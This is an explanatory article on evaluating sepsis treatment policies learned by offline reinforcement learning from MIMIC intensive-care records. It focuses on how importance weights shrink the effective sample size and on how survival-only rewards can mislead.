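# Small effective samples and ill-chosen rewards in offline reinforcement learning for medicine

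## How is a treatment policy learned and judged from past medical records?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that derives rules for a series of decisions from records of past decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its actions to collect more reward over time. In the offline version, the program learns from existing records and never acts. Medical researchers use it to search hospital records for treatment rules that might improve on what clinicians did, in problems such as fluid dosing, chemotherapy, mechanical ventilation and insulin delivery. They then use hospital records to estimate how patients would have fared under the new rules. That estimate can mislead even when the records contain every factor that influenced treatment, because few past patients received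 the care the new rule would have given, and because the reward, often survival alone, may not reflect what patients care about.

### Sepsis as the standard example

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Clinicians have traditionally set a target blood pressure, given intravenous fluids until they saw no further improvement, and then started vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) if the patient was still in shock. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and the right balance of fluids and vasopressors is still under debate. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, started from the lack of a universally agreed treatment. Clinicians therefore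 treat similar patients differently, and offline methods depend on that variation because records of identical care would hold no information about the alternatives.

The records usually come from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the third version, which covers 61,532 admissions between 2001 and 2012 and holds vital signs, medications, laboratory results, fluid balance, notes and survival data from the critical care units of a single large hospital in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, from the same hospital. Recent releases of MIMIC-IV contain 94,458 intensive-care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on software for querying the database.

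In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) set up the task in the way that most later studies copy. They divided the records of 17,083 adult sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III into 4-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours per admission.

The *state* is the summary of a patient's condition at one step. To define the states for their system, the AI Clinician, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the 4-hour summaries of 48 variables into 750 groups, so each state is a group number. The *action* is the treatment during the step. The researchers divided the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose into five levels each. The lowest level means none was given, and the other four each hold a quarter of the non-zero doses. Combining the fluid and vasopressor levels gives 25 possible actions.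 The top fluid level is fairly crude because it covers everything above 530 mL in four hours, so 600 mL and two litres count as the same action.

The *reward* is the number the algorithm receives after a decision. In this task it is zero until the end of the record, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Survival is usually measured at 90 days. A reward that arrives only at the end is a *terminal reward*. One patient's sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, which is at most 18 when 72 hours are divided into 4-hour steps.

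This set-up has lasted. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, listed 13 earlier sepsis studies, of which 11 used 4-hour steps, one of them alongside 1-hour steps. Two papers from 2026 keep the 25 actions: *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026), with 19,611 patients from MIMIC-III, and *medR* (2026), with 7,501 from MIMIC-IV. (The newer database is larger, but the second paper's rules for including patients are stricter.)

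### From records to a policy

A *policy* is a rule that maps a patient's state to a treatment, or to probabilities of treatments. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy names a single treatment for each state. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward that patients would collect if the policy chose all their treatments:

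$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward after decision $t$, $T$ is the horizon, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ denotes the average over the trajectories the policy would produce. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The AI Clinician used 0.99, so a reward of 100 after the last of 18 decisions counts as about 84 from the standpoint of the first.

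If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, a policy's value is its mortality rate on a different scale. When a share $m$ of patients die, the average reward before discounting is $100(1-m) - 100m$, or $100 - 200m$, so a mortality of 21% gives 58. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used a cohort with that mortality but discounted rewards at 0.95 over an average of 13 steps, which lowers the average to about 30. Values from two studies are comparable only if their rewards and discounts match.

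Learning a policy means searching for one with a high value. For the AI Clinician, the researchers took 80% of their MIMIC-III patients and counted how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times and converted the remaining counts to probabilities, producing a simplified model of how patients change under treatment. An algorithm called policy iteration then started from a random policy, computed its value in the model, switched every state to the action with the highest expected future reward, and repeated both steps until the policy stopped changing. Sun and Tang used a neural network instead of a table of counts, and barred any action whose estimated probability of being chosen by clinicians fell below a threshold. Dropping rare transitions and barring rare actions both keep the algorithm away from treatments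 with little data.

Learning produces a policy and, with a model of this type, a prediction of its value. This prediction is unreliable because the algorithm picks actions that the model rates highly, and some of those ratings are too high. In the 2018 experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, the model predicted a value of about 70 for its best policy, although a value of about 50 already corresponded to no deaths. Researchers therefore evaluate the finished policy separately, holding it fixed and estimating its value from patients whose records were not used in learning.

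The direct way to judge a policy is to treat patients by it and average the results. Starting there would be irresponsible, because a bad policy would harm people and a trial needs some prior evidence that the new treatment may be better. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. Three included a prospective human trial, two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on past records alone.

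### Estimating the value of decisions nobody made

Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's value from data that another policy produced. The *evaluation policy*, $\pi_e$, is the new rule, and the *behaviour policy*, $\pi_b$, is the set of probabilities with which clinicians chose each treatment. Hospital records list the treatments given but not their probabilities, so researchers have to estimate these. Sun and Tang, for instance, estimated them from the treatments that clinicians chose in the most similar patient states in the data.

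One family of methods reweights the patients. Those whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have given count for more, those whose treatment does not resemble it count for less, and the weighted average of their outcomes stands in for the outcomes of patients the policy never treated. The basic version, importance sampling, estimates the value from $N$ patients as

$$\hat V^{\pi_e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t=0}^{T_n-1}\frac{\pi_e(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}{\pi_b(a_{n,t}\mid s_{n,t})}$$

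where $R_n$ is patient $n$'s total reward, $T_n$ is the number of decisions in that patient's record, and $w_n$ is the *importance weight*.

In an invented example, clinicians made two decisions for one patient. They first gave a moderate amount of fluid and no vasopressor. Clinicians do this for half of such patients, and the new policy would do it with probability 0.8, so the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Four hours later they started a low dose of vasopressor. Clinicians do this for one in five such patients, and the new policy would do it with probability 0.6, so the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3. The importance weight is 1.6 × 3 = 4.8, because the new policy is 4.8 times as likely as the clinicians to make this pair of choices (0.48 versus 0.10). The patient survived, which has a reward of 100, and so adds 4.8 × 100 = 480 to the sum without discounting.

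The figure of 480 makes sense only as one term in an average over many patients, because no single patient can receive a reward that high. Most of the patients must have small weights to balance it. If the new policy were instead deterministic and prescribed fluids alone at the second decision, the second ratio would be zero, which would make the weight zero. The patient's survival would then add nothing to the estimate, however closely the first decision matched.

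The other family of methods models future reward. In fitted Q-evaluation, a common example, researchers train a regression model to predict the total reward that follows a given action in a given state. At the last decision, the target is the final outcome. One step earlier, it is the reward at that step plus the discounted prediction for the next state, using the evaluation policy's action there instead of the clinician's. Researchers repeat this step back to the first decision, where the average prediction over patients is the estimated value. Every patient contributes to the regression, including those whom clinicians treated quite differently from the policy. But where few patients received the action in question, the prediction is an extrapolation. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a survey, describes a trade-off between extreme variance in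 importance sampling and sensitivity to a wrong model in direct modelling. Some estimators combine the two methods.

### What a valid estimate requires

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, formally state two conditions. The first, sequential ignorability, concerns confounding, which is bias from a factor that influenced both treatment and outcome but was left out of the analysis. For example, sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so an analysis that ignores severity can make a helpful drug look lethal. Sequential ignorability holds if, among patients with the same recorded history, the clinician's choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under any sequence of treatments. It fails if a doctor gives more fluid because a patient looks grey and nobody records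 the patient's colour. No statistical test on the data can confirm this condition, and Namkoong and colleagues think it almost always fails when the behaviour policy is unknown.

Their other condition is *overlap*. If the evaluation policy might give a treatment to patients with a certain history, clinicians must sometimes have given that treatment to patients with the same history, or in symbols, $\pi_b(a \mid h) > 0$ whenever $\pi_e(a \mid h) > 0$. Gottesman and colleagues found a near-failure of overlap in 2018. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores (a 0 to 24 score of organ failure). Most such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained almost no examples of minimal treatment for these patients, and the algorithm rated it above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

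Given ignorability and overlap, the average of reward times importance weight over an unlimited supply of patients equals the value of the new policy exactly. A real study also needs enough patients whose care resembled the policy's, which a large database doesn't guarantee. Zhao points out that millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state.

A state also has to describe what was known before the decision. MIMIC-III dates laboratory results by when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician's states included some values that the clinicians had not yet seen. Fixed time steps can cause worse errors. Frost and colleagues looked for cases in MIMIC-IV where intensive-care patients on insulin infusions had a glucose reading before a dose change within the same interval. The standard procedure pairs each action with measurements from the previous interval,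 and in over 70% of these cases it made the reading look like a result of the dose change it had prompted. They then trained policies in a diabetes simulator, where policies trained on 4-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. Fitted Q-evaluation on data binned into 2-hour or 4-hour steps predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

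Finally, the reward has to measure the right thing. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended 90-day survival as the reward, arguing that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can worsen survival later. This is a good argument against using those short-term measures instead, but it does not establish that survival is enough.

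The other conditions can fail even when there is no confounding. Suppose a hospital chose every sepsis treatment by lottery, with all 25 actions equally likely whatever the patient's condition. Nothing outside the record could then influence treatment, so there would be no confounding. If a deterministic policy were evaluated on 10,000 of these patients, 16 (one in 625) would be expected to have received exactly what it prescribes after two decisions, and fewer than one (one in 15,625) after three. If the policy prescribes the highest vasopressor dose and the lottery left that dose out for safety, no number of patients would be enough to evaluate it. If the database recorded a blood pressure taken after a drug was given as though it came before, the drug's effect would be mistaken for part of the patient's condition before treatment. A reward for survival alone would give the same +100 for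 a patient who leaves hospital on permanent dialysis as for one who recovers fully.

### The two problems as Gottesman and colleagues stated them

Gottesman and colleagues (2018) attributed the shortage of usable patients to two features of the sepsis task. Trajectories ran to as many as 20 decisions with an outcome only at the end, and a deterministic policy gives weight only to patients whose treatment matched it at every decision. On average, about 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test data did. They also wanted clinicians to help choose the reward, particularly by judging whether keeping vital signs within a range improves long-term outcomes.

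The following January, several of the same researchers, including Komorowski, brought these points to medical readers in *Nature Medicine*. Their paper, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), suggested three questions for readers of such studies, including whether the algorithm had access to all the variables that influenced the clinicians' decisions, and "How big was that big data, really?" They explained that the number of patients who bear on the result depends on the policy being evaluated as well as on the database. This number tends to shrink with every added decision, and the remaining patients may not resemble the original cohort. They inferred that observational data will be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

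The remaining question is whether the system will behave as intended once it is in use, which depends partly on the choice of reward. An algorithm rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets may reach them with vasopressor doses that cause lasting harm. Gottesman and colleagues stated that such errors in the reward can lead to poor decisions even if the algorithm has every important variable and the evaluation is perfect.

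## Why do thousands of patient records shrink to a few dozen?

Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients but an effective sample size of about 25. This happened because each patient's importance weight multiplies one ratio per decision, and a product of many ratios is usually close to zero but occasionally very large.

### One disagreement removes a patient

When the policy being evaluated is deterministic, a patient's weight becomes zero if the treatment given differs even once from the one the policy would choose, even if the only difference is one level more fluid after 48 hours of matching treatment. Each match multiplies the weight by $1/\pi_b(a \mid s)$.

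Suppose clinicians agree with the policy at 70% of decisions, and agreement at one decision is independent of agreement at the others. The share of patients with agreement at all 13 decisions is $0.7^{13}$, or about 1%, so 3,855 patients leave about 37. Other rates of agreement and other horizons give these numbers:

| Agreement per decision | Left after 5 decisions | Left after 13 | Left after 20 |
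|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 0.5 | under 0.01 |
| 70% | 648 | 37 | 3 |
| 90% | 2,276 | 980 | 469 |

Real agreement varies more than this between patients. If clinicians agree with the policy 90% of the time for half the patients and 50% of the time for the other half, the average is still 70%, but about 490 patients remain after 13 decisions. The count is higher because of the first half, whose treatment was never much in dispute and who make up nearly all of the remaining patients.

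The length of stay matters in the same way. Suppose half of the 3,855 patients have 4 decisions and half have 22, which again averages 13. At 70% agreement, about 463 short-stay patients match throughout, and fewer than one long-stay patient does. In the data of Gottesman and colleagues, too, the matching patients had much shorter stays than the rest. The weights are supposed to correct for this imbalance. A short-stay match has a weight of $1/0.7^{4}$, about 4, and a long-stay match has a weight of $1/0.7^{22}$, about 2,560. If one long-stay patient matches, that patient therefore outweighs all 463 others together, which a count of the matching patients would not show.

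### Kish's formula

Weighted importance sampling divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_{n} w_n R_n}{\sum_{n} w_n}$$

Each patient then has a share of the estimate, and the shares add up to one. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short derivation of how precise such an average is. Treat the weights as fixed numbers and the outcomes as independent, all with variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_n^2 / (\sum w_n)^2$. A plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ outcomes has variance $\sigma^2 / n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

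$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

The formula is named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 worked out how much precision a survey loses when its respondents have unequal weights. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025), a guide to survey software, gives an equivalent formula, the sample size divided by $1 + CV^2$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

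Here are five invented patients. The first is the patient from the earlier example, whose two decisions gave a weight of 4.8.

| Patient | Weight | Share of the estimate | Squared weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 80% | 23.04 | survived |
| 2 | 0.6 | 10% | 0.36 | died |
| 3 | 0.4 | 7% | 0.16 | survived |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3% | 0.04 | survived |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | died |
| Sum | 6.0 | 100% | 23.60 | |

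The effective sample size is $6.0^2 / 23.60$, or about 1.5. It would be 5 if all five weights were equal and 1 if only one weight were non-zero. With rewards of +100 and −100 and no discounting, the estimated value is 80. If the first patient had died, the estimate would be −80.

Some clinical papers use the same term for a simpler quantity, the number of patients with non-zero weights. The 25 that Gottesman and colleagues reported is such a count. For the five patients above, the count is 4. Kish's figure cannot exceed the count, and equals it only when all the non-zero weights are the same. For example, two patients might each receive the treatments that a deterministic policy recommends at three decisions. If clinicians choose the recommended treatment half the time at each decision for one patient and a fifth of the time for the other, the weights are 8 and 125, which gives a count of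 2 but a Kish figure of 1.1.

For stochastic policies, the number of patients with nonzero weight can be useless as a measure of effective sample size. Sun and Tang softened their deterministic policies by mixing in 10% of the estimated behaviour policy, so each disagreement multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of zero. Every patient in the test set is then counted, even though five disagreements cut a patient's weight by a factor of 100,000. Sun and Tang used Kish's formula, which accounts for how unequal the weights are.

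### Policies that leave some choice

A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to several treatments, so it rarely gives anyone a weight of zero. The sample still shrinks. At any one decision, the ratio $\rho = \pi_e / \pi_b$ averages exactly 1 over the clinicians' choices, provided that overlap holds, because

$$\sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)} = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid s) = 1.$$

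The average weight is therefore also 1, however long the trajectory. In a large sample, Kish's formula then gives $N$ divided by the average squared weight. If the decisions are independent, the average squared weight is the product of the average squared ratios.

If the squared ratio averages 1.2 at each decision, the average squared weight after 13 decisions is $1.2^{13}$, or about 10.7. The effective sample is then about 9% of the original, or about 360 of 3,855 patients. After 20 decisions, the average squared weight is about 38, and the effective sample is under 3%, or about 100 patients.

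Even a moderate departure from clinicians' practice can produce an average squared ratio of 1.2. If clinicians divide evenly between two treatments, a policy that picks one of them 72% of the time has this ratio. To keep half the sample after 13 decisions, the policy could pick that treatment no more than about 62% of the time. The same formula applies to a deterministic policy. If clinicians give the prescribed treatment 70% of the time, the average squared ratio is $1/0.7$, and dividing $N$ by $(1/0.7)^{13}$ gives the earlier figure of 37 patients.

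*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the basic estimator lies between two exponential functions of the horizon. It also proves that the estimate converges to zero as the horizon grows, even though its average over repeated samples is correct at every horizon. The two-treatment example shows how both can be true. Half the clinicians' choices multiply the weight by 1.45 and half by 0.55, so one of each multiplies it by about 0.8. After 20 decisions, the typical weight is about 0.1, but the average is still 1 because a few patients have very large weights. The largest possible weight, more than 1,600, belongs to a patient who received the favoured treatment all 20 times. This happens to about one patient in a million. If the sample doesn't include patients with very large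 weights, the basic estimate is too low.

### How many patients does importance sampling need?

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, identify the average squared weight as the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The effective sample size is $N$ divided by this average, so it falls as the new policy moves further from the clinicians' choices. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews a guarantee that, for bounded outcomes, importance sampling is accurate once the sample is much larger than the average squared weight.

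That condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a sharper threshold based on another divergence, named after Kullback and Leibler. It is the average logarithm of the weight when the evaluation policy makes the decisions:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\left[\log w\right]$$

They proved that a sample of roughly $e^{D}$ is necessary and sufficient if the logarithm of the weight is usually close to its average. A much smaller sample fails with high probability for some outcomes. They also proved essentially the same result for weights that sum to one.

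When decisions are independent, their contributions to $D$ add up over the trajectory, so their contributions to $e^{D}$ multiply. For the deterministic policy with 70% agreement, $e^{D}$ after 13 decisions is about 103, which corresponds to one matching patient in 103. For the policy that favours one of two treatments 72% of the time, $e^{D}$ is about 4 after 13 decisions and 8 after 20, while the average squared weight is 10.7 and 38. Chatterjee and Diaconis make the same comparison with binomial distributions and conclude that sample sizes based on the variance can be needlessly large. Both $e^{D}$ and the average squared weight still grow exponentially with the horizon.

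The theorem shows how fast the required number of samples grows, but it is of little help in choosing an actual sample size. Owen calculated that its guarantee holds at 95% confidence only with more than $6.55 \times 10^{12}$ times $e^{D}$ samples. Importance sampling may work with far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Rare outcomes require larger samples. To estimate the probability of a rare event with small relative error, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace $D$ with the divergence for the cases in which the event occurs. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates this bound and derives a simple necessary and sufficient condition. If 5% of patients would die under the new policy, and their treatments diverge from the clinicians' choices about as much as everyone else's, the sample-size threshold for estimating mortality is 20 times higher.

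### More patients or fewer decisions

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a bound that shows how little a bigger database helps. Let $C$ be the largest ratio that can occur at any decision, $H$ the horizon and $n$ the number of patients. Up to constants, the error of importance sampling is at most

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C^{H}}{n}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

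where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The number of patients appears once, in the denominator, and the horizon appears as an exponent. At 70% agreement, doubling the number of patients makes up for fewer than two extra decisions. To have 37 matching patients after 26 decisions instead of 13, a study would need about 398,000 patients, more than four times the number of intensive-care stays of every kind in recent releases of MIMIC-IV.

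An upper bound alone doesn't show whether a cleverer analysis of the same weights could do better, but *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) rules out two obvious approaches. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, yet its squared error can still grow as $2^{H}$. Weighted importance sampling can need on the order of $2^{H}$ trajectories to reduce its squared error by a constant factor.

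Part of the problem, however, comes from importance sampling itself. Jiang and Xie describe an example with one state and two actions, in which past decisions were made by coin toss. A moderate amount of data is enough to estimate the average reward of each action, but the variance of importance sampling for a deterministic policy still grows exponentially with the number of decisions, because the method treats every sequence of actions as a separate case. The effective sample size therefore measures how much of the data can be used with whole-trajectory weights. Other estimators can use more of it if the recorded state captures everything relevant about the patient.

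### What else shrinks the sample

The more treatments there are to choose from, the harder it is for a patient's record to match the policy being evaluated. Jiang and Xie note that if researchers could design the past treatments without knowing which policy they would later evaluate, the best choice would be to randomise evenly, which makes $C$ equal to the number of actions. Under even randomisation, one trajectory in 8,192 matches a deterministic policy over 13 decisions when there are two actions, and one in about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ does when there are 25. Clinicians choose more predictably than this, but finer treatment categories still reduce the number of matches. If a study splits each dose level in two and clinicians use both halves equally, agreement at each decision falls from 70% to 35%, and the expected number of matches among 3,855 patients falls from 37 to about 0.005. Coarse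 categories avoid this loss by treating different doses as the same treatment.

Rare treatments shrink the effective sample far more than the policy's use of them would suggest. If clinicians give a drug to 1% of patients at each decision and the policy would give it to 10%, the average squared ratio is $0.1^2/0.01 + 0.9^2/0.99$, about 1.82. After 13 decisions, 3,855 patients give an effective sample of between one and two. If the policy instead moves a common treatment from 50% to 59%, also a shift of nine percentage points, the average is 1.03 and the effective sample is about 2,500. A new policy is most interesting where it recommends something clinicians seldom do, but those recommendations also shrink the effective sample the most.

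The effective sample size also depends on how many decisions the policy makes differently from clinicians. Owen gives a structurally similar example from outside medicine, estimating the probability that a ten-task software project, expected to take about 18 days, would take more than 70. He simulated 10,000 projects with every task four times as long on average and reweighted the results to correct for this, so each weight was a product of ten ratios. The effective sample size was 4.9, and one project had 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and simulated 200,000 projects, which gave an effective sample size of about 7,470, or 3.7% of the sample instead of 0.05%. In the hospital example, suppose a policy copies the clinicians' own probabilities at ten of the 13 decisions and prescribes a fixed treatment at the other three, with 70% agreement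 at each. It keeps about 1,320 of the 3,855 patients.

Shorter time steps divide the same care into more decisions. Seventy-two hours contain 9 decisions at 8-hour steps and 72 at 1-hour steps. The effective sample size shrinks less than it would if these decisions were independent, since a clinician who leaves an infusion running makes much the same choice every hour. The loss is still large. Among one set of policies that Sun and Tang compared on validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 at 8-hour steps but only about 80 at 1-hour steps. Longer steps give larger effective samples, but they blur the order of measurements and treatments, so the choice of step cannot be based on effective sample size alone.

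All of these calculations treat the clinicians' probabilities as known, but in practice a model estimates them. The weights are divided by these probabilities, so underestimates do the most harm. If 37 matching patients should have equal weights, but the model gives a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.1 for a treatment that one of them received, that patient's weight becomes 50 times too large. The patient then has 58% of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls from 37 to about 3. Small errors also compound. If the model makes every probability for a patient a fifth too low, that patient's weight is about 18 times too large after 13 decisions.

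The model's probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that clinicians should have chosen about 10% of the treatments to which it gives a 10% chance. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that, on sepsis data, deep neural networks gave badly calibrated probabilities. A simple model that looks up the most similar patients was better calibrated and led to better evaluations. Sun and Tang followed this advice, and also found that evaluating with a neural network's probabilities gave low effective sample sizes.

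### Where the measure misleads

The derivation of Kish's formula treats the weights as fixed, but Owen cautions that they are not really fixed and are linked to the outcomes. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) examined the consequences in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. The quantity of interest is $N$ times the variance of a plain average over $N$ patients treated under the new policy, divided by the variance of the weighted average actually used. This ratio depends on the outcome. Deriving Kish's formula from it requires ignoring the bias of the weighted average, which can be considerable in small samples, and making two approximations that remove the outcome.

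A study therefore gets the same effective sample size for 90-day survival as for a rare drug reaction. If the new policy were identical to the clinicians' own, every weight would be 1 and 1,000 patients would count as 1,000. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of not appearing in the data. Elvira and colleagues make the same point with the tails of a normal distribution, where the relative error grows without limit while the effective sample size stays at $N$.

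The formula can overstate or understate the effective sample size. In one of their simulations, the sampled distribution had the right shape but was off-centre, and the formula always overstated the true effective size, by more as the mismatch grew. In another, the sampled distribution was too wide, and with larger samples the formula sometimes understated it. A low figure therefore does not prove failure. Zipf and Valliant describe a survey of 50 mental health organisations, chosen with probability proportional to their number of beds. Kish's formula gave an effective sample size of about 8, while a measure that accounts for the link between beds and spending, the outcome of interest, gave about 70. The survey's designers had chosen the unequal probabilities to suit that outcome. In off-policy evaluation, the two policies determine the weights, and there is little reason to expect such a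 favourable match.

Kish's figure also cannot fall below 1, even though 3,855 patients are in theory worth about 0.00005 of a patient when the average squared ratio is 1.2 and there are 100 decisions. Elvira and colleagues consider it a major defect that the formula cannot be used to detect an estimator with infinite variance. The usual alternative, estimating the variance from the same weighted data, is no safer. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that an estimate will probably pass this test by some fixed sample size, no matter how many samples the problem needs.

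They suggest measuring the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated simulated samples. In the five-patient example the share is 80%, and its inverse, 1.25, is another effective sample size. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a further one, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives 2.0 for the same weights. All of these are calculated from the weights in the sample, so none can account for patients missing from it.

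Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which their own test fails. There are 100,000 equally common kinds of patient record, and under a new policy one of those kinds would make up half of all records. A sample of 3,855 has a 96% chance of missing that kind entirely. If it does, every patient in the sample has a weight of 0.5, so the effective sample size is the full 3,855, even though half of what would happen under the policy is missing from the data. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and weighted importance sampling removes that sign by dividing by their sum.

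Suppose a policy copies the clinicians for 900 moderately ill hospital patients and gives the 100 sickest a treatment nobody has ever received. Each of the 900 has a weight of 1 and each of the 100 has a weight of 0, so the effective sample size is 900 out of 1,000, even though overlap has failed for the patients most likely to die and the estimate describes only the other 900.

A behaviour model that is too crude can also make the effective sample size misleadingly high. Suppose there are 200 patients, and clinicians give the treatment recommended by the policy being evaluated to 90% of one half and 10% of the other. About 100 patients match the policy, 90 from the first half and 10 from the second. With the correct weights, 1.1 and 10, the effective sample size is 36. A model that does not distinguish the two halves estimates a 50% chance of receiving the treatment for everyone, so all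 100 matching patients get the same weight. The effective sample size rises to 100, but 90% of the weight now falls on a group that makes up half the population.

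## What does a small effective sample do to a study's conclusion?

### The 2018 sepsis experiment

Gottesman and colleagues tested whether standard estimators could tell a learned sepsis policy from plainly bad ones. They took 19,275 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, with 47 measurements for each 4-hour interval, and sorted the intervals into 750 states. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and evaluating it on the other 3,855.

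Gottesman and colleagues tried four estimators. The first two were per-decision importance sampling, which gains little in this task because the only reward comes after the last decision, and a doubly robust estimator, which corrects a model's predictions with importance-weighted errors. The other two were versions of these that divide by the sum of the weights. The true value must lie between −100 and +100, but the first pair's estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider. The second pair gave believable estimates, though the researchers warned that the first pair's wild results should lower confidence in these too. All four estimators depend on the same few patients, and dividing by the sum of the weights keeps an estimate within a sensible range even if it is wrong.

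The researchers compared the learned policy with the clinicians' own, with random treatment, and with never giving fluids or vasopressors. According to the weighted doubly robust estimator, only the learned policy had a fairly narrow spread of values above the clinicians' value. But the medians of all four policies were close, and this estimator carries over overestimates from its model, which had predicted values higher than would be possible even if no patients died. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model, the learned policy's possible advantage disappeared, and never giving either treatment appeared to be best.

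Evaluating a policy of never treating gives weight only to patients who never received fluids or vasopressors, most of whom were already at low risk. In principle the weights correct for this, because a very sick patient whom clinicians left untreated would get a very large weight and represent all the similar patients who were treated. But the data contained hardly any such patients, so dividing by the sum of the weights makes the mild cases represent the whole cohort.

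*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) describes the same flaw in a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Clinicians rarely do this, so the weights of most patients who died fall towards zero, and most of the negative rewards disappear from the estimate. Clinicians withhold treatment mainly when a family decides to stop extraordinary interventions, and those patients are also unrepresentative. Partly for this reason, Nanayakkara and colleagues left off-policy evaluation out of their sepsis study.

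The learned policies tended to undertreat patients with very high SOFA scores, which was a milder form of this fault. Importance sampling could not expose the mistake because the test data also lacked the patients needed to reveal it. A different artefact appeared when intubation was the only treatment an algorithm could choose. The algorithm recommended it noticeably more often than clinicians did, apparently because it had no other way to respond to patients who needed more care. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the choices.

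The 25 or so patients whose treatment matched the learned policy stayed for an average of about 15 hours (3.7 four-hour intervals), compared with 52 hours (13 intervals) in the data as a whole. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment in each state matched 167 of the 3,855 patients, whose average stay was about 24 hours (6 intervals). A deterministic policy cannot get much closer to clinical practice than that, so 167 is roughly the most patients one could match in this set-up.

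Short stays can also raise the estimated value even if no more patients survive. Because of discounting, a survivor adds about 83 after 3.7 intervals but 51 after 13. If 21% of patients died in both groups, the short-stay group would have a value of about 48 and the full cohort about 30. Unless the weights fully corrected for length of stay, some of that difference would look like an improvement in care.

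### Plots of mortality against dose difference

Instead of using importance weights, some earlier studies plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. A U-shaped plot, with mortality lowest where the difference is zero, seems to show that the policy recommends the right dose. These plots use every patient, so they appear to avoid the problem of small samples.

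Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the dose their learned policy recommended and the dose clinicians gave, and got a U-shaped curve. They got much the same curves for random treatment and for no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

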